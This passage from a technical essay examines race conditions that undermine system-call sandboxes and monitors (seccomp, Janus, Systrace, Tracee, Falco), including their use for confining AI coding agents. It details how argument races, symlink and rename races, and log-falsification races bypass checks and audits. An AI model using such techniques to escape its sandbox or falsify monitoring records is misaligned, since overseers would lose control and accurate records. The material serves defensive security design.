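Brauner's concern was partly about `clone3`, which Linux 5.3 had just introduced. Other developers had objected that filters would be unable to inspect its flags. Brauner replied that seccomp should not limit the design of new calls, and should instead be extended to read the structures behind pointers.

By May 2020 Cook had narrowed the goal to supporting only calls with "extensible arguments", such as `openat2` and `clone3`. Edge quotes him on a "grudging consensus" that inspecting the arguments of all system calls would be extremely disruptive for very little gain. Under Cook's proposal, seccomp would copy the call's argument structure and add it to the record that the filter reads. The call would then use the same copy.

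These structures are harder to filter because they can grow. The one for `openat2` has three fields of eight bytes each. If a future version adds a fourth, programs built for that version will pass 32 bytes, but an older filter will have rules for only the first 24. If the new field contains zero, the program isn't using the new feature and the filter can ignore the field. Otherwise the filter should refuse the call. Jann Horn, the security researcher who had warned about `io_uring`, suggested giving filters an operation that tests whether all bytes after a certain position are zero.

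Classic BPF has no operation for reading the memory behind a pointer. Sarai, who designed the scheme for extensible arguments, wondered how a filter could follow pointers inside these structures and mentioned new instructions as one possibility. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, answered "Please don't. cbpf is frozen" (quoted in Cook 2020). He pointed instead to extended BPF (eBPF), a larger instruction set that he said would soon be able to copy a program's memory and follow pointers to any depth, without changes to the system calls. He conceded that the race would remain a concern, and Cook replied that seccomp itself must copy the memory to avoid the race.

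Starovoitov also doubted that shared copies would scale. The `bpf` system call reads its structure differently for each operation, and he asked whether seccomp would have to repeat that logic and do the same for every other call. Sarai (2020) replied that only calls that opted in would change, and that `openat2` and `clone3` were much simpler than `bpf`. He argued that filtering these calls without a shared copy would be "almost useless".

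Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, dismissed the question of pointers inside structures ("They exist. Deal with it.") and did not want seccomp to become much more complicated because of them. This made the design easier. In *seccomp feature development*, the slides for an August 2020 session, Cook limited the design to one level of structure. Developers would add support for individual system calls where someone had shown a need for it.

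Cook's slides explicitly exclude path names. A path is not a stable reference to a file, and he considered LSMs better suited to checks on the file itself. Under this plan, a filter could have checked whether an `openat2` call would open a file for reading or writing, but not which file. Sandboxes could then have permitted `openat2` with restrictions instead of blocking it, but the filter still could not have enforced a rule such as "write only below /work".

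The plan did not reach the kernel in the following years, although two other items from the same list did. A supervisor can now place an open descriptor into the target, and the kernel can skip filters for calls that the filters always allow. In September 2024, Sarai presented a more detailed plan for structures in his slides *seccomp × pointers*. Without this feature, the default filters of containers were already making it hard for systemd and other tools to use the safer path lookup that `openat2` offers, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *seccomp filtering for struct pointers* (2024). Sarai's design would append the structure to the filter's 64-byte record, so the record's size would depend on the call and perhaps on each use of it. He had not settled how the kernel's checker for filters should handle the varying size.

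### Fixing the argument for a supervisor

A supervisor that sends a continue response has the same problem a filter would have, because it checks one copy of an argument and the kernel then fetches another. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, proposed a fix for Sandlock, a sandbox for AI agents that runs without root privileges. A supervisor could tell the kernel to save a copy of an argument, and the continued call would use that copy. The patches changed four places where the kernel fetches paths, socket addresses, the arguments of new programs, and the buffers of simple reads and writes.

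Brauner (2026) rejected this within a day. He did not want logic for saved arguments spread across the file system code and the rest of the kernel, and he expected it to cause security problems. He wrote that any such feature must be general enough to need no special code in the system calls.

Wang's second version did not change the fetching code. The supervisor would pass its own copy of the data to the kernel, which would open the file, bind the socket or write the data in the target's place. Lutomirski (2026) pointed out that almost no system call works this way inside the kernel, so covering many of them could require extensive changes. He also objected to Wang's description of the threat as "adversarial AI agents", because the problem for the kernel is untrusted tasks that may share memory, whatever wrote their code.

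Lutomirski suggested keeping the data in the target's memory but preventing the target from changing it. Wang's third version, from June 2026, does this by having the kernel add a sealed, read-only region to the target's memory, with contents controlled by the supervisor. In a later revision, the supervisor can also point the argument register into this region before the call continues. The kernel still reads the path a second time, but the target's threads can no longer change it between the two reads. After the call, the kernel restores the original registers, because some programs may expect them to be unchanged.

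This repairs the argument race without changing each system call to use saved copies, but it does not prevent a semantic race. Wang and Lutomirski were still discussing the third version on 23 June 2026, and the later revision, which supports only x86-64, was still a patch under test. So in mid-2026 Linux had no feature for reading a path in a seccomp filter, and the path could still change after a continue response. It is uncertain whether the kernel has accepted Wang's patches since then.

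### Filters written in eBPF

Besides following pointers, the eBPF filters that Starovoitov had in mind could store data in maps, which keep their contents between runs, and call helper functions in the kernel. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, added such filters to a modified Linux 5.15.

With a map, a filter can count. One of their filters limits how often a program may use a particular operation of `keyctl`, a call for managing cryptographic keys:

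```
if the call is keyctl and the operation is JOIN_SESSION_KEYRING:
    if count >= limit:    fail with EPERM
    count = count + 1
allow
```

Attackers had exploited a kernel bug by repeating this operation until an internal counter overflowed. Most programs need the operation only once or twice. The filter checks the count and increases it in separate steps, so two threads calling at the same moment might both pass when only one more call is allowed. That hardly matters for this bug, but a rule that allows something exactly once would need to guard against this race.

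An eBPF filter can also remember which phase a program has reached and apply a separate list of allowed calls to each phase. Servers need some calls only while starting up and others only while serving requests. With classic filters, the start-up phase must also allow every call the program will need later, because a later filter cannot restore a permission. Using separate lists reduced the calls allowed during start-up from 101 to 45 for Memcached, a data cache. Across six servers, the reduction ranged from 33.6 to 55.4 percent.

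Keeping state between system calls would not be enough for a filter in an agent sandbox to enforce the rule "no network after reading a secret". The filter could record that the secret had been opened and refuse `socket` calls from then on, but it would first have to identify the `openat` call that opens the secret, which requires reading the path behind the pointer.

Jia and colleagues therefore also added helpers for reading a program's memory. eBPF's existing helpers can read it but don't prevent the race. The new ones either copy the data into memory that only the kernel can access or make the original data unwritable. The copy prevents the race only if the system call uses it too. Write protection keeps the original data unchanged until the system call reads it, but it applies to a whole page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, so it also blocks harmless writes to other data on that page.

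To measure the cost of filtering, Jia and colleagues timed `getppid`, a call that does almost no work. Their policy refused 245 other calls and allowed the rest:

| Type of check | Processor cycles for `getppid` |
|---|---|
| No filter | 244 |
| Classic filter, default form | 493 |
| Classic filter, arranged as a binary tree | 329 |
| eBPF filter | 332 |
| Filter skipped because it always allows the call | 298 |
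| Supervisor, through user notification | 15,045 |

The eBPF filter was about as fast as a well-arranged classic filter, and the call took about 45 times as long with a supervisor. Sending every call to a supervisor raised average response times in the six servers by 48 to 188 percent. These figures do not cover the helpers that read a program's memory, so the slowdown from checking paths this way is unknown.

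The objections to using eBPF in seccomp are more about safety and whether it is needed than about speed. When other developers proposed it in 2018, Cook wanted to keep classic BPF until there was an overwhelmingly good reason to change. According to Edge, he also worried that eBPF was changing quickly, and he wanted "absolutely zero surprises" in seccomp. Because eBPF is a larger language, it would expose more kernel code to untrusted filters, including a checker and a compiler in which researchers have found bugs. Jia and colleagues argue that there is now a good enough reason to switch, because filters need to count system calls and apply different rules in different phases of a program. They also argue that formally verified checkers will make eBPF safe in the long term.

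Until then, an administrator could limit their filters to privileged processes. This would suit container managers that run as root, but it would exclude ordinary programs that confine themselves, which are among seccomp's main users. Cook wrote in 2020 that he would accept eBPF if every workable design for inspecting arguments turned out to need it, but seccomp still used classic BPF in mid-2026. His general attitude had not changed much. Hill-Daniel (2026) quotes a message about an unrelated patch in which Cook asked to add complexity to seccomp only where it is absolutely needed.

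### Requests that never reach the filter

Even a filter that could read paths safely would miss operations that a program requests through `io_uring`, because the program puts these requests in a queue shared with the kernel instead of making a separate system call for each one.

The filter does run when the program calls `io_uring_enter` to have the queue processed. But if seccomp read the queue at this point, the program could change a request after the check and before the kernel fetched it, so the problem of two copies would return. In another mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program can submit requests without making any system call. A reader commenting on Edge's article asks when a filter would run in that case, and how the kernel should report that it refused one request but accepted the others.

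In 2020, even blocking the call that creates a queue did not fully prevent a process from using `io_uring`. Cook's slides describe how a process could receive the descriptor of an existing queue through a local socket, map the queue into its memory and use it without any `io_uring` call. A filter cannot block only the transfer of descriptors, because `recvmsg` receives both descriptors and ordinary messages. The kernel no longer allows `io_uring` descriptors to be sent over sockets.

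Cook thought LSMs were best placed to control `io_uring`. An `io_uring` request to open a file reaches the same file-opening code as `openat`, including its LSM hooks, so an LSM rule applies to both.

Administrators can also turn the interface off. Since Linux 6.6, they can do this with the setting `kernel.io_uring_disabled`. At 0, the default, any process may create a queue. At 1, only privileged processes and members of a chosen group may, and at 2, no process may. Existing queues keep working when an administrator selects 1. Docker has removed the `io_uring` calls from its default allow-list, so a container using that profile cannot create a queue even if the kernel would allow it. An agent sandbox with its own filter has to block `io_uring_setup` itself, and must not start the target with a queue already open.

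## How can an argument change after it has been checked?

Garfinkel illustrates the argument race with a Janus policy that lets a program read `/tmp/foo` but no other file. His example uses two processes that share memory, but the race also works with two threads of one process, labeled A and B in this table.

| Step | Event | Path in the target's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls `open` for reading and passes the address of the path. | `/tmp/foo` |
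| 2 | Janus's hook in the kernel intercepts the call and puts thread A to sleep. | `/tmp/foo` |
| 3 | Janus reads the path, finds it in the policy and allows the call. | `/tmp/foo` |
| 4 | Thread B writes a different path to the same address. | `/etc/shadow` |
| 5 | The kernel resumes the call, copies the path and opens the file. | `/etc/shadow` |

Thread A now holds a descriptor for the password file. Janus correctly read the path in step 3 and correctly applied the policy. Any log it keeps will contain an access to `/tmp/foo`.

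The kernel still applies its own permission checks in step 5, so a program without root privileges could not open `/etc/shadow` this way. But it could open any file its user may read, such as that user's SSH keys, which only the path rule protects.

A program that mistimes the write loses little. If thread B writes before step 3, Janus reads `/etc/shadow` and the call fails with an error. If thread B writes after the kernel has made its copy, the program opens `/tmp/foo`, which the policy permits. The program can continue in either case, unless the monitor ends it at the first refusal.

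### What the race needs

An argument race can happen only if the argument is indirect, another thread or process can write to the memory it points to while the caller waits, and the monitor and the kernel each copy the argument separately.

Another thread cannot change a direct argument after the check, because the monitor and the kernel both use the register values that the kernel saved at entry. In the example, the flags of `open` are in a register, so thread B cannot turn thread A's request to read into a request to write. Thread B can change the bytes of the path but not the address passed to `open`.

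Besides threads, a sandbox has to monitor debugging interfaces such as ptrace, and memory that separate processes share through `mmap` or the older System V shared memory calls. Watson told The Register (2007) that scripting languages with shared memory might well support attacks on system call wrappers, because their memory accesses are fairly predictable in practice. Sandbox designers therefore should not assume that a Python script from a model is too high-level to win such a race.

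### How hard is the race to win?

Garfinkel described argument races as a problem he had met while building Janus. Watson wanted to know whether attackers could exploit them in working systems. In 2007 he tested three systems on a 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon:

- GSWTK, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Watson used it on FreeBSD.
- Systrace passes each decision to a user process. It shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD, and Watson attacked two policies built on it. One was Sysjail, which confines processes that may be running as root. The other was a prerelease feature of Sudo that records what people do with another user's rights.
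- CerbNG applies a list of rules inside the FreeBSD kernel.

He bypassed the protections of all three. Of the 23 GSWTK wrappers available for Unix, 16 had at least one flaw. He confirmed the attack by experiment on some wrappers and inspected the others, so he did not demonstrate an attack on all 16.

Watson sorts the flaws by what goes wrong. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, the access check goes wrong, as in the Janus example. In a time-of-audit-to-time-of-use race, the log describes an action that never happened. A time-of-replacement-to-time-of-use (TORTTOU) race affects wrappers that replace an argument with a safer one. The program changes the argument again before the kernel copies it, so the replacement has no effect.

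The table shows some of the wrappers Watson examined.

| Wrapper | Purpose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `dbexec` | start only programs whose paths are in a database | Access check: a different program starts. |
| `dbsynthetic` | show the program a made-up file system by replacing paths | Substituted argument: the program gets around the replacement. |
| `conwatch` | record network connections | Audit record: the address and port are false. |
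| `imapd.wr` | raise an alert if a mail server behaves unusually | Audit record: the alert never comes. |
| `callcount` | count system calls | Nothing found |
| `noadmin` | refuse all privileged operations | Nothing found |

The last two wrappers never read the program's memory. `callcount` uses only the system call number, and `noadmin` uses the kernel's record of the process's rights. Like `callcount`, a seccomp filter is safe from argument races because it doesn't read the program's memory.

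Sysjail had a flaw in how it replaced arguments. If a confined program asks to bind a socket to 0.0.0.0, which means every address of the machine, Sysjail substitutes the jail's one address. In the attack Watson describes in his Cambridge lecture, the program restores 0.0.0.0 before the kernel copies the address. The kernel then binds the socket to every address, so the program escapes its network confinement.

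Watson also measured the race window, the time between the two copies. At 3.2 GHz, a microsecond is 3,200 processor cycles.

| Check | Window in cycles | Window in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| GSWTK, inside the kernel | often 5,000 to 15,000 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Systrace, with a user process | over 100,000 | over 31 |
| Sudo's check of `execve`, through Systrace | over 430,000 | over 134 |

The windows are longer with Systrace because the machine has to switch to the user process and back before the call can continue. Watson found that the shorter windows were not measurably harder to exploit. He reports a 100 percent success rate across the systems but does not give the number of attempts. The result is plausible because overwriting a short path takes far less time than even the shortest of these windows.

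Making the monitor faster therefore does not make it safer. Measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest that user notification on current Linux is no faster than GSWTK was. Restricting the program to one processor core would not help either, because the kernel may run another thread whenever a system call has to wait. Watson exploited the race on single-processor machines this way.

These are old experiments on BSD systems, and some of the software was never meant for serious use. One of GSWTK's developers writes in a comment under Edge's *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (2007) that his group knew about the problem and that GSWTK was a research project. Systrace, however, was part of two operating systems. Watson writes in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), his conference report on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that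 all affected vendors had at least six months' warning and some had many years.

Edge points out that Linux kernel developers discourage wrappers and do not export the system call table that a wrapper would need to modify. But the race that Watson exploited on BSD can also occur on Linux, where a supervisor that sends a continue response leaves the same gap between the check and the kernel's use of the argument.

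### False records

A monitor that only logs calls has the same problem. In another example from Watson's lecture, a program opens `/home/ko/.forward`, a file that can redirect a user's mail. The intrusion detector reads the path after the kernel has copied it. By then the program has changed the original to `/home/ko/Inbox`, so the detector receives that name even though the kernel opens `.forward`.

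If the logger read the path before the kernel did, the program could still change it between the two reads. Sudo's monitor read the command line before the kernel did, and Watson made it record false commands, which hid everything the attacker did afterwards from the audit trail. A record made from the program's memory can be wrong whether the logger reads that memory before or after the kernel does, so a reliable record has to come from the kernel's own copy.

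Garfinkel considers logging harder than sandboxing in some ways. A sandbox can refuse a call that would make later calls hard to interpret, while an intrusion detector usually has to watch passively and handle whatever the program does. People may also be less willing to accept a slowdown from a tool that only reports intruders than from one that keeps them out.

Modern tracing tools also have this problem. Tracee, a Linux security tool from Aqua Security, records system calls with eBPF programs attached to the kernel. Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* gives the example of a program that calls `execve` with the path "/bin/ls". Tracee reads and reports the path, but another thread changes it to "/bin/bash" before the kernel copies it. The log then records a command that lists a directory, although the program started a shell.

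Tracee's developers responded by also recording events at LSM hooks, such as `security_bprm_check`, which runs when the kernel checks the program file it is about to execute. If the `execve` event shows `/bin/ls` and the hook's event shows `/bin/bash`, someone has probably changed the path in between. Aqua Security gives this race as the main reason Tracee uses LSM hooks.

The two names can differ for harmless reasons. On many Linux distributions, `/bin` is a symbolic link to `/usr/bin`, so a call for `/bin/ls` resolves to `/usr/bin/ls`. Comparing the two log entries also only detects a change and does not prevent it, so the shell may already be running when somebody reads the alert.

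Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) gives similar advice to developers of such tools. An eBPF program cannot reliably take the kernel's locks, so its developer has to choose carefully where to attach it. A good place is right after the kernel has read the user's data.

Falco, an open-source tool that raises alerts when system calls match its rules, shows why developers don't always follow this advice. It used to produce one event when a call began and another when it ended. *Disable support for syscall enter events* (2024), a proposal by Falco's developers, reports a test of how much tracing slowed the Redis database on a cloud machine with eight processors. Redis handled about 64,000 write requests per second without tracing and about 42,000 with nearly all its calls traced. Events at the start of calls took up roughly half of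 the tracing time in the kernel.

The developers wanted to drop these events, since the events at the end could carry the same information. But by the end of a call, a program has had the whole duration of the call to change a path. Falco was using the start events as a protection against this race for five calls, `connect`, `open`, `creat`, `openat` and `openat2`. The proposal treats `connect` separately from the other four:

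- For `connect`, Falco takes the network address from the kernel's own data once the call has finished. The program's copy of the address no longer matters.
- For the four calls that open files, a small program in the kernel saves the arguments at the start of the call and adds them to the event at the end.

Falco 0.42.0 removed the start events from its output. According to Falco, this makes monitored programs up to 20 percent faster, and Falco still captures a few calls internally as they start, because of the race.

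The protection for `connect` is stronger than the protection for the other calls. For those calls, Falco still copies the path before the kernel does, so a program could change it between the two copies. This gap is much shorter than the whole call, but Watson's results suggest that a short gap does little to prevent an attack. The developers know this is not a complete solution. *Disable support for syscall enter events* names hooks deeper inside the kernel as the long-term remedy, but Falco's drivers did not support them at the time.

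### Stopping other threads from writing

The race depends on memory that others can write to, so one defence is to prevent writes while the monitor decides and the kernel makes its copy. Paweł Dawidek, one of CerbNG's developers, tried making the pages that hold the arguments read-only for the duration of the call. Watson accepts that this stops argument races if implemented correctly, but a well-behaved thread that writes to unrelated data on the same page gets a memory fault that its programmer had no reason to expect.

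The implementation is also hard to get right. The same physical memory can appear at several addresses and in several processes, and the kernel has to protect it everywhere it appears. If the memory belongs to a mapped file, the kernel must stop programs from changing it with ordinary writes to the file. It must also prevent the program from replacing the protected page with a writable one. Watson found that CerbNG had protected some pages incorrectly and left gaps while it was copying the arguments.

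Systrace reserves an area in each process's memory, the "stack gap", for replacement arguments that are longer than the originals. Its author, Niels Provos, suggested that this area could also resist attacks through shared memory, because each process has its own. Threads can still change arguments there, because they share all of their process's memory. Watson's experiments on OpenBSD indicate that the protection can fail without threads too, because a process can replace the area with memory that it shares with another process. Each argument protected this way also requires an additional copy.

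Early versions of Janus used a stricter form of the same idea. They made the target create a read-only region in its own memory, copied the arguments into it and checked the copies. Garfinkel stresses that this is only correct if Janus also controls `mmap`, `mprotect` and `mremap`, which the target could use to change the region. The GSWTK developer who commented on Edge's article called a read-only page without such control "just a band-aid", because the process could make the page writable again.

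Both are right, but about different versions of the method. The copy is safe from the target's threads if the monitor refuses every call that could alter the region, but missing even one leaves it unprotected. Garfinkel's team doubted whether it could restrict access to the region well enough and whether the method would be fast enough, and abandoned it. Subterfugue, another tool of the time, did the same thing using only ptrace, which made it prohibitively slow. Wang's sealed region of 2026 revives the idea but has the kernel protect the region.

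A simpler approach is for the monitor to refuse any call whose argument is in shared memory, which it can check in `/proc`, where Linux describes running processes. Even in private memory, an argument can change if the memory is mapped from a file, because changes to the file may show through until the process first writes there. Garfinkel's remedy is for the monitor to read the argument and write the same bytes back, which forces the kernel to give the process its own copy.

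This method needs no changes to the kernel and little programming, but it excludes every program with more than one thread. In 2003 that seemed acceptable to Garfinkel, because relatively few Linux programs used threads. It would be a serious restriction for a coding agent today. Node.js, Java and Go programs routinely start several threads, so the sandbox would refuse many of the tools the agent needs.

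### Giving the kernel the checked copy

The other line of defence leaves the program's memory alone and removes the second copy. The later version of Janus worked this way. Its kernel module has a table of system calls that lists which arguments are in memory. When the target makes one of these calls, the following happens:

1. The module copies the arguments into a buffer in kernel memory that belongs to the calling thread.
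2. It changes the addresses in the thread's saved registers so that they point to this buffer.
3. It sets a flag that permits the kernel to fetch this call's arguments from kernel memory.
4. Janus reads the arguments from the buffer and decides.
5. If Janus allows the call, the kernel uses the same buffer.

Thread B can still overwrite the original path, but nothing reads it again. Garfinkel is confident in this method even for multithreaded programs, mainly because it is easy to verify. No untrusted process can write to the kernel's buffer.

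Copying arguments adds code to the kernel, where mistakes do more damage. The whole module had fewer than 2,000 lines, and about a quarter of them handled this copying. Most of the arguments that mattered were paths and socket addresses, so one table could cover most calls.

Garfinkel was more worried about the flag in step 3. The kernel normally refuses to read a program's arguments from kernel memory, because otherwise the program could use a system call to access the kernel's own data. Janus sets the flag to suspend this rule during the call. If the module forgot to change an address, such as one inside a structure, the target might be able to supply an address in kernel memory itself. This could be worse than the argument races that the copying is meant to prevent. Garfinkel's team also considered giving the Janus process more detailed control over the copying, but decided that this would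 give an unprivileged process too much power.

SLIC, a research system for adding code to existing operating systems, intercepts calls by changing the kernel's tables of functions or by patching its routines (Ghormley, Petrou and colleagues, 1998). According to Watson, it keeps a cache for each thread so that an extension and the kernel see the same bytes. Once either has copied part of the program's memory, all later reads during the call come from the cache. The cache holds only what they have read, and unrelated data on the same page remains writable.

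SLIC's cache has to replace the kernel's copying routines, because the race would remain if only the monitor used the cache. SLIC also has to copy and keep every indirect argument, including those that no policy checks. Watson calls the slowdown significant. Ghormley and colleagues found that calling an extension takes about as long as an ordinary procedure call, so most of the slowdown probably comes from copying rather than interception.

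For some system calls, the kernel reads an argument and writes its results to the same memory, which causes problems for both caches and read-only pages. A read-only page interferes with writing the result, and a cache may return the old contents after the kernel has written new ones. None of the protected systems that Watson examined handled this case correctly, but this made little difference in practice because their sample policies did not control those calls.

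Lee Badger, one of GSWTK's designers, suggested accepting the race and repairing the damage. The wrapper would look at the result after the call and act if the program had changed something in between. Watson objects that some effects are hard to undo, such as a deleted file or a connection that another machine has already received, and that the check after the call is also open to races.

The GSWTK developer who commented on Edge's article thought the kernel would have to change, and he outlined a design much like the one Lutomirski sketched in 2019. He expected it to slow everyone down and could not imagine the kernel developers accepting it.

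Janus's kernel buffer came closest to solving the problem, but Janus still did not support multithreaded programs. Garfinkel explains that threads can share a current directory as well as memory. While thread A waits in `open("shadow")` with `/tmp` as its current directory, thread B can change the shared directory to `/etc`. The kernel then opens `/etc/shadow`, even though the argument has not changed.

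## Why can an unchanged path lead to a different file?

Even if nobody can alter a path after the monitor has read it, the kernel may open a different file from the one the monitor checked. A path only tells the kernel how to search for a file, and a second search may find a different one, which attackers exploit in semantic races.

According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the search for a path that doesn't begin with a slash starts at the process's working directory or, for calls like `openat`, at a directory whose descriptor the program passes. The kernel follows symbolic links during the search, up to a limit of 40. The component `..` leads to whatever directory is the parent at that moment. The result for `a/b/c` therefore depends on the starting directory and on every directory and link along the way. To determine where a path leads, a monitor has to do the same search before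 the kernel does.

### Races that leave the string alone

In one of Garfinkel's examples, a policy lets a program write to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but only read `/tmp/baz`. At first, `/tmp/foo` is a symbolic link to `/tmp/bar`.

| Step | Event | Where `/tmp/foo` leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A calls `open` on `/tmp/foo` for reading and writing. | `/tmp/bar` |
| 2 | Janus follows the link, finds that both names are writable, and allows the call. | `/tmp/bar` |
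| 3 | Process B removes `/tmp/foo` and creates a new link with the same name. | `/tmp/baz` |
| 4 | The kernel resolves the path and opens the file for writing. | `/tmp/baz` |

Process A can now write to a file that the policy makes read-only. Process B can make its calls before Janus's check, as long as they take effect after it.

Renaming a directory can also make an unchanged path lead to a different file, even without a symbolic link. Suppose the policy allows access only below `/tmp`, and process A's working directory is `/tmp/foo/bar`.

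| Step | Event | Where `../../etc/shadow` leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A calls `open` on `../../etc/shadow`. | `/tmp/etc/shadow` |
| 2 | Janus resolves the path, finds that it is below `/tmp`, and allows the call. | `/tmp/etc/shadow` |
| 3 | Process B renames `/tmp/foo/bar` to `/tmp/bar`. | `/etc/shadow` |
| 4 | The kernel goes up two levels from `/tmp/bar` and reaches the root directory. | `/etc/shadow` |

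The rename stays inside `/tmp`, so the policy permits it. Garfinkel notes that Unix programmers know symbolic link races well but have hardly studied this kind of race, which can also occur outside sandboxes. The `rm` command once had a similar flaw. If someone moved a directory higher in the tree while `rm` was deleting its contents, `rm` could go up too many levels on its way back and continue deleting from the root directory.

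Threads add more possibilities, because they can share a working directory, a root directory and a descriptor table. One thread can change the working directory while another thread's `open("shadow")` is waiting, or change the socket while a `bind(7)` is waiting. It can also replace the descriptor that a relative path starts from. Suppose thread A calls `openat(5, "config")` for writing, where descriptor 5 refers to `/work`. After the monitor approves the call, thread B calls `dup2(6, 5)`, where descriptor 6 refers to `/ref`, a directory that the policy makes read-only. The kernel then opens `/ref/config` for writing.

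Garfinkel suggests that a kernel module could let the monitor lock a thread's working directory and descriptors while it decides whether to allow a system call. Locking them might be safe because they belong to the monitored program. That reason does not apply to directories in the file system, which all processes on the machine share.

Garfinkel does not report how often these attacks succeed. Watson's 100 percent success rate was for argument races, which he focused on because they don't depend on the internals of a particular kernel or wrapper. A semantic race may be somewhat harder to time, since process B has to make a system call, which the monitor may also delay. But process B can keep swapping the link while process A retries, so a sandbox shouldn't rely on that difficulty.

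### One path in two processes

A monitor can also get a path wrong without a race, if it resolves the path in its own process. The same string can then mean different things to the monitor and the target:

| Path | What the monitor finds | What the target gets |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | a file in the monitor's working directory | a file in the target's working directory |
| `/etc/passwd`, after the target has changed its root directory with `chroot` | the machine's own file | a file below the new root |
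| `/proc/self/cwd/notes.txt` | a file in the monitor's working directory | a file in the target's working directory |
| `/work/data/a`, where the target has a private mount on `/work/data` | a file in the ordinary directory | a file in the mounted file system |

`/proc/self` refers to whichever process accesses it, so the monitor finds information about itself there instead of the target. Mounting a file system on a directory makes the directory's path lead to the mounted file system. Linux can give a process a private set of mounts, called a mount namespace, so the monitor may not have the target's mounts. Even if the monitor and target share their mounts, a new mount between the check and the use can make the path lead to a different file. A seccomp filter can help by refusing the calls that create mounts.

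`/proc` also contains what look like symbolic links to each process's open files, such as `/proc/self/fd/3`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, these "magic links" are references to the files themselves. Reading one produces a name, but that name may no longer belong to the file if someone has deleted the file or mounted something over it. A monitor that checks this name against a policy is therefore checking something the kernel does not use to find the file.

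Hard links cause a different problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and the Linux manual page *symlink(7)* describes it as "indistinguishable from the original file". Suppose `/work/notes` and `/home/alice/.bashrc` are hard links to one file. A program that writes to `/work/notes` changes the commands that Alice's shell runs when it starts. The monitor can resolve `/work/notes` correctly and find no symbolic link, because `/work/notes` is itself a name of that file.

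A monitor must therefore check both names when the target calls `link`, which creates hard links. If it checks only that the new name is below `/work`, the target can create a permitted name for a forbidden file. This check does not cover hard links that existed before the sandbox started. One remedy is to put `/work` on its own file system, because hard links cannot cross between file systems.

### Why resolving the path first does not help

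An obvious response is to convert each path to canonical form before checking it. A canonical path is absolute and contains no `.`, `..` or symbolic links. Janus needed something like this anyway, because a policy that names `/tmp/foo` must also apply when a program refers to the same file as `../foo`.

The conversion is harder than it looks, partly because system calls differ in how they treat a symbolic link at the end of a path. `stat` follows the link, while `lstat` describes the link itself. If `/tmp/foo` is a link to a file `bar` that doesn't exist yet, the shell command `echo hello > /tmp/foo` creates `/tmp/bar`, but `mkdir` doesn't follow the link. Janus first did the conversion in its own process and missed some of these cases. Garfinkel's team then had the kernel module call the kernel's own code on behalf of the target, so that the conversion took the target's root directory and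 `/proc/self` into account. This change also shortened the policy engine by several hundred lines.

The canonical path is correct when the monitor resolves it, but the kernel has to search for the file again when it carries out the call. After Janus has resolved `/tmp/foo` to `/tmp/bar`, process B can replace `/tmp/bar` with a link to `/tmp/baz`. With sufficient permissions, it can also replace `/tmp` with a link to `/etc`. Forcing the target to use the canonical path doesn't prevent this, because any component of that path can become a link after the check.

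In *Ostia*, a later paper about a broker-based sandbox, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum admit that copying and canonicalizing paths in the kernel had left Janus open to other races. They attribute these races to the architecture, in which the monitor checks permission and the operating system grants access separately. Developers of such monitors had moved more and more work into the kernel and given up supporting multithreaded programs, but this removed only some of the races.

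### A wrong verdict without an attacker

These races can also happen by accident, because ordinary tools replace symbolic links. Suppose a sandbox lets a coding agent write below `/work` and read below `/cache`, a store of packages that several projects share. The agent has been editing a local copy of a library, so `/work/deps/lib` is a symbolic link to `../src/lib`. The agent then starts a build that installs the published version of the library while reformatting the project's configuration files.

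| Step | Event | Where `/work/deps/lib/config.json` leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The formatter opens the file for writing. | `/work/src/lib/config.json` |
| 2 | The monitor resolves the path, finds that it is below `/work`, and allows the call. | `/work/src/lib/config.json` |
| 3 | The package manager creates a link to `/cache/lib-1.5` under a temporary name and renames it to `/work/deps/lib`. | `/cache/lib-1.5/config.json` |
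| 4 | The kernel resolves the path and opens the file. | `/cache/lib-1.5/config.json` |

The formatter overwrites a file in the shared store, and every project that uses version 1.5 gets the change. The user who runs the agent owns the store, so the kernel's permissions don't prevent this. The monitor logs what looks like a harmless write below `/work`.

Both tools are behaving normally. Renaming a finished link over the old one is good practice because other programs then never find the link missing.

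The monitor may also refuse a write that it would have permitted a moment later, if the package manager is switching from the store to the local copy. The build fails, but it works when someone runs it again. An agent that reads the error message may start changing file permissions to fix a problem that no longer exists.

An automatic check leaves very little time for the link to change, so the write will rarely reach a different file from the one checked. This becomes much more likely if the monitor asks a person to approve the write, because the build may replace many links while the call waits for an answer.

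### Three attempts to ban links

Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent symbolic link races by forbidding some operations, which he based on his team's own experience.

The first defense was to stop the target from creating links to files that it is not allowed to access freely. If every link led to a harmless file, the target would gain nothing by winning a race. But unsafe links may already exist, and processes outside the sandbox may create more. The target can rename one of these links to the path that the monitor has just approved.

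The second attempt was to forbid the target to create or rename symbolic links. This fails because a relative link can lead to a different file when a directory moves. Suppose a directory `/spare` contains a link called `foo` to `../quux/baz`, and no directory called `/quux` exists yet. The monitor approves a write to `/tmp/foo`, which is an ordinary file. Another process then renames `/tmp` to `/quux` and `/spare` to `/tmp`, without creating or renaming a link. Now `/tmp/foo` is a link to `/quux/baz`, the file that was previously `/tmp/baz`, which the policy makes read-only. The attack requires permission to rename these directories, but it works even if the monitor examined every reachable link at the start.

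In the third attempt, Janus would refuse to open a path that ended in a symbolic link. In case someone created a link after the check, it would also add the flag `O_NOFOLLOW` to the call, which makes `open` fail if the last component is a link. But the flag has no effect on earlier components, so the kernel still follows a link at `/tmp` when it opens `/tmp/foo`.

Garfinkel concludes that forbidding operations can't solve the problem in general without making the sandbox fragile whenever a path contains a link. He adopts a method that careful Unix programmers use. The program enters one directory at a time, reads any link it finds, checks where the link leads, and takes the next step from its current working directory. Each step involves only one name, and nothing else can change the program's working directory unless the program has threads that share it.

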